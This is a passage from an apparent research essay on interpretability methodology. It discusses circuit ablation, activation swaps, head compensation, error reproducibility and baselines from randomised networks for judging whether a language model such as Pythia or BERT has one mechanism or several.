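The study's swaps between frequency bands also don't separate rival explanations. Copying the model's whole state at the last word transferred the answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, whether or not the bands matched. But these figures come from late layers, where the state at the last word already contains most of what the network needs to answer. The swap would succeed however the model had found the answer, as with the explanation that a layer holds the total.

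Removing the circuits, first separately and then together, is more informative:

| Connections removed | Two separate pathways | Two descriptions of one pathway |
|---|---|---|
| First circuit | Behaviour remains | Behaviour fails |
| Second circuit | Behaviour remains | Behaviour fails |
| Both circuits | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

In the Pythia models, removing a single circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. This rules out a complete second pathway that shares no connections with the circuit. Partly overlapping pathways remain possible, because removing one would also damage the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that only targeted removal of several circuits could show whether the model contains alternatives or the search merely finds several descriptions of one mechanism.

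Removal can also mislead, because when researchers disable important attention heads, other heads sometimes increase their contribution to compensate. If the behaviour survives, we know that a second pathway can produce it, but not whether that pathway was active before the removal. To find out, we also need swaps in the otherwise intact network. These should copy whole components where possible, and we should compare the resulting states with those that real inputs produce.

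Errors on individual examples are more useful if we know how reproducible they are. Suppose we test one circuit twice, with different random replacements for the activations outside it, and it makes errors on different examples each time. Then a κ near zero between its errors and another circuit's is not evidence that the two use different mechanisms. But if each circuit repeats its own errors and the two circuits' errors are unrelated, the difference between them is real and needs an explanation.

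Randomised networks help with the opposite problem, a test so weak that almost any explanation passes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one experiment, the researchers used simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers did better than guessing in every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the result in any layer from those of 100 randomised copies. The same comparison would work for circuits and alignments. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomised ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If the randomised networks yield just as many perfect explanations, the number found in the trained network is no evidence that it has several mechanisms.
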